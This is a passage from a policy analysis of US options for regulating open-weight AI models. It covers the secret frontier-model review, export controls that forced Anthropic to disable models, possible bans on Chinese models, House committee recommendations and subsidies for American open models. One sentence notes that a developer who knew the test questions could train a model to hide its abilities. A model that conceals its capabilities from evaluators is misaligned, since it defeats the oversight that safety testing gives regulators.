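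Critics also object that the process favours large companies. Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still secret on 10 September. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the companies that have read the rules are large. Open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, and a coalition from the left and the right wants the White House to publish the framework.

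One reason to keep the test questions secret is that a developer who knew them could train a model to hide its abilities. That does not justify secrecy about the threshold, the deadlines or what happens when a model fails, which small developers need to know before they spend money on training.

The review may also be less voluntary than it sounds. Industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping it would be risky, especially if safety concerns arose later. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter who said the administration had begun to dictate who could use the newest models, a decision Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the administration approves private companies' releases.

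### Restricting the most capable models

A stricter government could require a licence before anyone publishes the weights of a model above a certain level of danger. The authority would have to come from Congress or export law, since the June order provides none. American export rules generally don't cover published information, so the Commerce Department would have to change them to cover weights posted online.

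The department has already used export law against closed models. On 12 June it told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. Anthropic waited about two weeks for limited permission to release Mythos 5 again, according to *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026).

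The episode supports arguments for both closed and open models. Officials who fear that a model is dangerous can have it switched off within hours if it is closed, but not after an open release. But the episode also gave any allied government that relied on Fable 5 a good reason to want weights that Washington cannot withdraw.

The strongest argument for restricting release is that it gives defenders time. AISI and others estimate that open models are roughly four to seven months behind closed ones at cyber attack, so keeping the best American weights private might delay attackers by a similar period. The value of the delay depends on how fast defenders fix their systems. If organisations fix 30% of their remaining vulnerable computers each month, 17% are still vulnerable after five months (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17), compared with 77% if they fix 5% a month (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). The inspections of South Korean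 financial firms suggest that some organisations are closer to the 5% rate.

The main objection to restricting a model's release is that a foreign developer will soon publish something similar. The restriction would then deprive American developers and users of a model without keeping it from anyone else. One reply is to make the restriction temporary. The 2025 export rule took a similar approach by freeing closed models from control once a better open one existed. A licence requirement could likewise cover only dangerous capabilities that no public model has, and lapse once one does.

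A restriction would also face a free-speech challenge. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The case concerned export rules that limited a law professor's freedom to post encryption programs online. Weights are less clearly protected, because nobody can read them as a programmer reads code. But researchers exchange and study them, so a court might protect them too. The government would probably argue that it was regulating what the model can do, not what its developer wants to express. A narrow rule based on test results would be easier to defend than a ban on publishing all large models.

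Independent research would suffer as well. The crosscoder study found unexpected political features in Chinese and American models because anyone could examine their weights. If only Chinese companies published their best weights, outside researchers would come to know Chinese models better than American ones. A government could let vetted researchers examine restricted weights in a secure laboratory, but whoever chose the researchers might leave out a developer's harshest critics.

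Pentagon officials want the benefits of openness and some control over it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, promoted open source in May. In June he said that companies should be "careful and thoughtful" about models that could serve as cyber weapons, according to *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026). His example was Anthropic's Mythos, a closed model, but the concern applies at least as much to a model that anyone can download.

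### The argument from dependence

The case for restricting Chinese models rests partly on the fear that other countries will come to depend on them. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes in detail how this might happen.

In the first of Luong's two feedback loops, a Chinese company publishes a model, and developers around the world adapt it. Other Chinese companies learn from the results and publish better models, which attract more users. The number of Chinese open models rose from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025. The number of American ones rose from 213 to 622, but Chinese models overtook them in total downloads from Hugging Face in August 2025. By the end of that year, developers had published more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. Lower prices also help attract users. In January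 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, although they had the same score on a general index.

The second loop runs through Chinese industry. Factories use small, specialised models, which produce data about real machines and products. Developers can use the data to improve the models, which factories then use more widely. Luong argues that American limits on chip sales do little to slow this loop because small models need less computing power.

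Beijing supports both loops. Some regions have offered to halve cloud companies' electricity bills, and the government subsidises the use of models that are already cheap. Luong leaves open whether China chose this strategy or adopted it because it lacks advanced chips.

The evidence is stronger for the first loop than for the second. Downloads and derivatives are easy to count, though a download doesn't show that anyone uses the model. One of the main examples of the second loop is a factory in Guangdong that saved about $140,000 a year by inspecting products with AI, which is far from a lasting national advantage. Luong also repeats a venture capitalist's rough estimate that 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese models, but one investor's impression is poor evidence for such a large claim.

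The kind of dependence also matters. An American company that runs Qwen on its own server helps the first loop mainly if it publishes a derivative. Alibaba has leverage because it can stop publishing new versions or charge for them, and the company would then have to switch to another model. EdgeRunner apparently moved from Llama to gpt-oss without much trouble, but an organisation with hundreds of products built on one model might find switching harder.

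### After Kimi K3

U.S. officials considered new limits on Chinese models in July 2026, after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 2026) describes the debate as a revival of an earlier push for a ban. But *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), citing Axios, reports that officials were looking for ways to discourage use without an outright ban, such as limiting government purchases and issuing cybersecurity warnings.

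The Commerce Department had also considered adding several Chinese AI companies to its Entity List in 2025. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* describes this as a way to block American access to their technology, which seems to be a misunderstanding. The list restricts exports to a company but does not stop Americans from downloading what it publishes. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025 and still published GLM-5.3 for anyone to use. CNAS seems to overlook this listing when it writes that no Chinese AI developer has faced American sanctions of any kind since 2024.

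A full ban would require other powers, such as those the Commerce Department used in 2024 to stop Kaspersky selling its antivirus software in the United States. Open-weight files are easy to copy and disguise, and Uko notes that a ban on them could be nearly impossible to enforce. Uko also notes that critics expect a ban to stifle innovation and encourage monopolies.

Even an imperfect ban can change behaviour. Large companies would mostly obey because they have lawyers and auditors, and defence contractors would because they could lose their government business. Hobbyists and criminals would not obey. A ban would therefore reduce American companies' reliance on Chinese models without weakening attackers who use them.

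*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the administration had not added any more developers of Chinese open models to the Entity List over distillation. Its firmest step was the order that removed DeepSeek from civilian agencies. In November it considered a milder measure. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Treasury and White House officials had discussed requiring companies to disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. It was unclear whether the idea had much support.

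Disclosure would cost less than a ban and give customers useful information, but a notice that left out where the model runs might mislead them. Airbnb, which uses Qwen for customer service, told Reuters that it runs its few Chinese models only through approved American providers that keep the data separate. Without that detail, a notice would make Airbnb look no different from a company that sends customers' messages to China.

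The government might have to start with its own use of AI models. In September, Reuters reported that a federal website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations, according to AsiaOne.

The administration has done more to limit the computing power available to Chinese developers. On 16 November it issued a rule that took effect immediately and requires foreign data centres serving customers in China and several other countries to identify who uses their advanced American chips. Chinese companies could previously rent such chips abroad, although the United States bans the sale of the most advanced ones to China (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). The rule may slow the training of future Chinese models but does not affect those already published.

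Business groups oppose tighter limits on open models. On 2 December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to these models, arguing that they lower AI costs across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

### What the House committees recommend

On 20 November, two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into Chinese models. They studied the models' origin and training, how companies acquire them, and whether American firms have an alternative to expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones (House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026).

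The committees' report makes 12 recommendations, and *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the main ones. The committees want a national programme to build American open-weight models, a standard for recording where a model comes from, and an AI bill of materials. They also want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically and bar them from work on federal contracts and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Other recommendations would penalise developers that distil American models without permission.

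The contracting ban would be much broader than the DeepSeek order, which names one developer and its affiliates. It would probably cover Composer 2, whose maker, Anysphere, now belongs to SpaceX, a Pentagon supplier.

The committees obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash, held classified briefings, and consulted AI developers and security executives. This is good evidence of why these three companies chose Chinese models, but not of how common such models are across the economy, because the committees picked companies that were using them and acknowledge that much of the use is hard to track. Outsiders also cannot check the report's classified annex.

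The House Homeland Security Committee compares Chinese models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE. The House Intelligence Committee warned about both companies in 2012, but small phone networks kept buying from them because the equipment was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

The comparison with phone equipment is persuasive about timing, because a cheap product can spread widely before anyone acts on a warning. It is weaker on the difficulty of removal, since replacing phone equipment took years, while the committees estimate that replacing a model can take months. But a renamed derivative of a model may go unnoticed, unlike an antenna, which an inspector can see. The recommendations on records are therefore more urgent than the analogy suggests.

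Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favours a hard line on China, told Smalley that companies will always put low prices before security. If he is right, disclosure and warnings will achieve little until there is a cheap American alternative.

### Paying for American open models

The AI Action Plan promised support for open models, but the follow-up has been uneven. The Energy Department started the Genesis Open Models Initiative to promote them. In early September, a bill to encourage the use of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones advanced in Congress, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). But the White House left open-weight AI off its August list of 15 technologies critical to national security, as Stan (2026) noted in *The US critical tech list has crypto,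 not open-weight AI*.

*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) proposes that the US government set standards for performance and safety and promise in advance to pay any American developer that publishes a model meeting them. Developers would carry the risk of failure, so the payment would have to be large. If training a model costs $1 billion and a developer sees a 40% chance of qualifying, it needs a promise of more than $2.5 billion to expect a profit, unless it has other income from the model. Hedlin thinks the whole programme would need tens of billions of dollars.

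The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) describes a bargain with the leading AI companies, which want protection from antitrust law so they can cooperate against security threats, including distillation. In return, they would have to release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. Other companies could then plan around the releases, which they cannot do when a release is a one-off.

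Both plans would help military users more than most other users. American forces cannot use many of the best open models because those models are Chinese, so a better American one would give them more choice. A civilian company that can already use Chinese models such as Kimi would gain less.

The main objection to the subsidy is that the government would be paying to arm its rivals, since the PLA could download the subsidised model too. Supporters can reply that an American model adds little to what the PLA can already use while better Chinese models are public. That reply would no longer hold if the subsidy achieved its aim of helping American models catch up.

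Under Hedlin's third proposal, closed developers would sell American open developers the right to train on their models' answers. The open models would get better and remain lawful to use, but Chinese developers could then download them and gain many of the abilities that Anthropic and OpenAI are trying to stop them from distilling. According to the Manhattan Institute, the same worry helps explain why the leading companies do not publish even their older models. It may also make them reluctant to accept the antitrust bargain.

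Hedlin argues that the United States could use its lead in safety research to make open models less dangerous, and that China would be more willing to agree on common standards if both countries published advanced models. Both arguments are plausible. Filtering training data has worked in experiments on biological knowledge, though it is less promising for hacking. The diplomatic benefit is speculative because no such agreement exists yet.

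Funding can avoid some of the difficulties with compulsory testing. A government that pays for a model can require a test of its dangerous capabilities as a condition of payment, without needing the power to license what anyone else publishes. A developer that objects to the test can decline the money and still release its model. The condition would close the gap in the August framework only for developers that accept it, but these would include the ones most likely to produce an advanced American open model with public support.

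### The options compared

The options can be combined, and the House committees combine three of them. The table covers each option separately. "Evidence" means tests, official records or past events support the entry, and "judgement" means the entry is a prediction.

| Option | Military supply | Adversaries' capability | Outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund domestic open models | More models that forces may lawfully use (judgement) | Little change while Chinese models are better, more if an American one overtakes them (judgement) | Better, because researchers can study base models (evidence) |
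| Leave release alone and monitor | No change at first (evidence) | Rises as developers publish better models (evidence) | Researchers keep their access (evidence) |
| Test before release | New models arrive weeks later (judgement) | Falls only if a bad result stops or changes a release (judgement) | Poor while the US framework stays secret (evidence) |
| Restrict the most capable releases | Forces rely more on closed vendors for the best models (judgement) | Delayed until a foreign developer catches up, recently after about four to seven months in cyber work (evidence for the lag, judgement for the delay) | Worse, because outsiders cannot examine the best American weights (judgement) |
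| Restrict foreign models | Little change for US forces, which already avoid DeepSeek, but fewer choices for contractors (judgement) | No change, because adversaries keep the files (evidence) | Better if companies disclose what they use, worse if a ban also covers researchers (judgement) |
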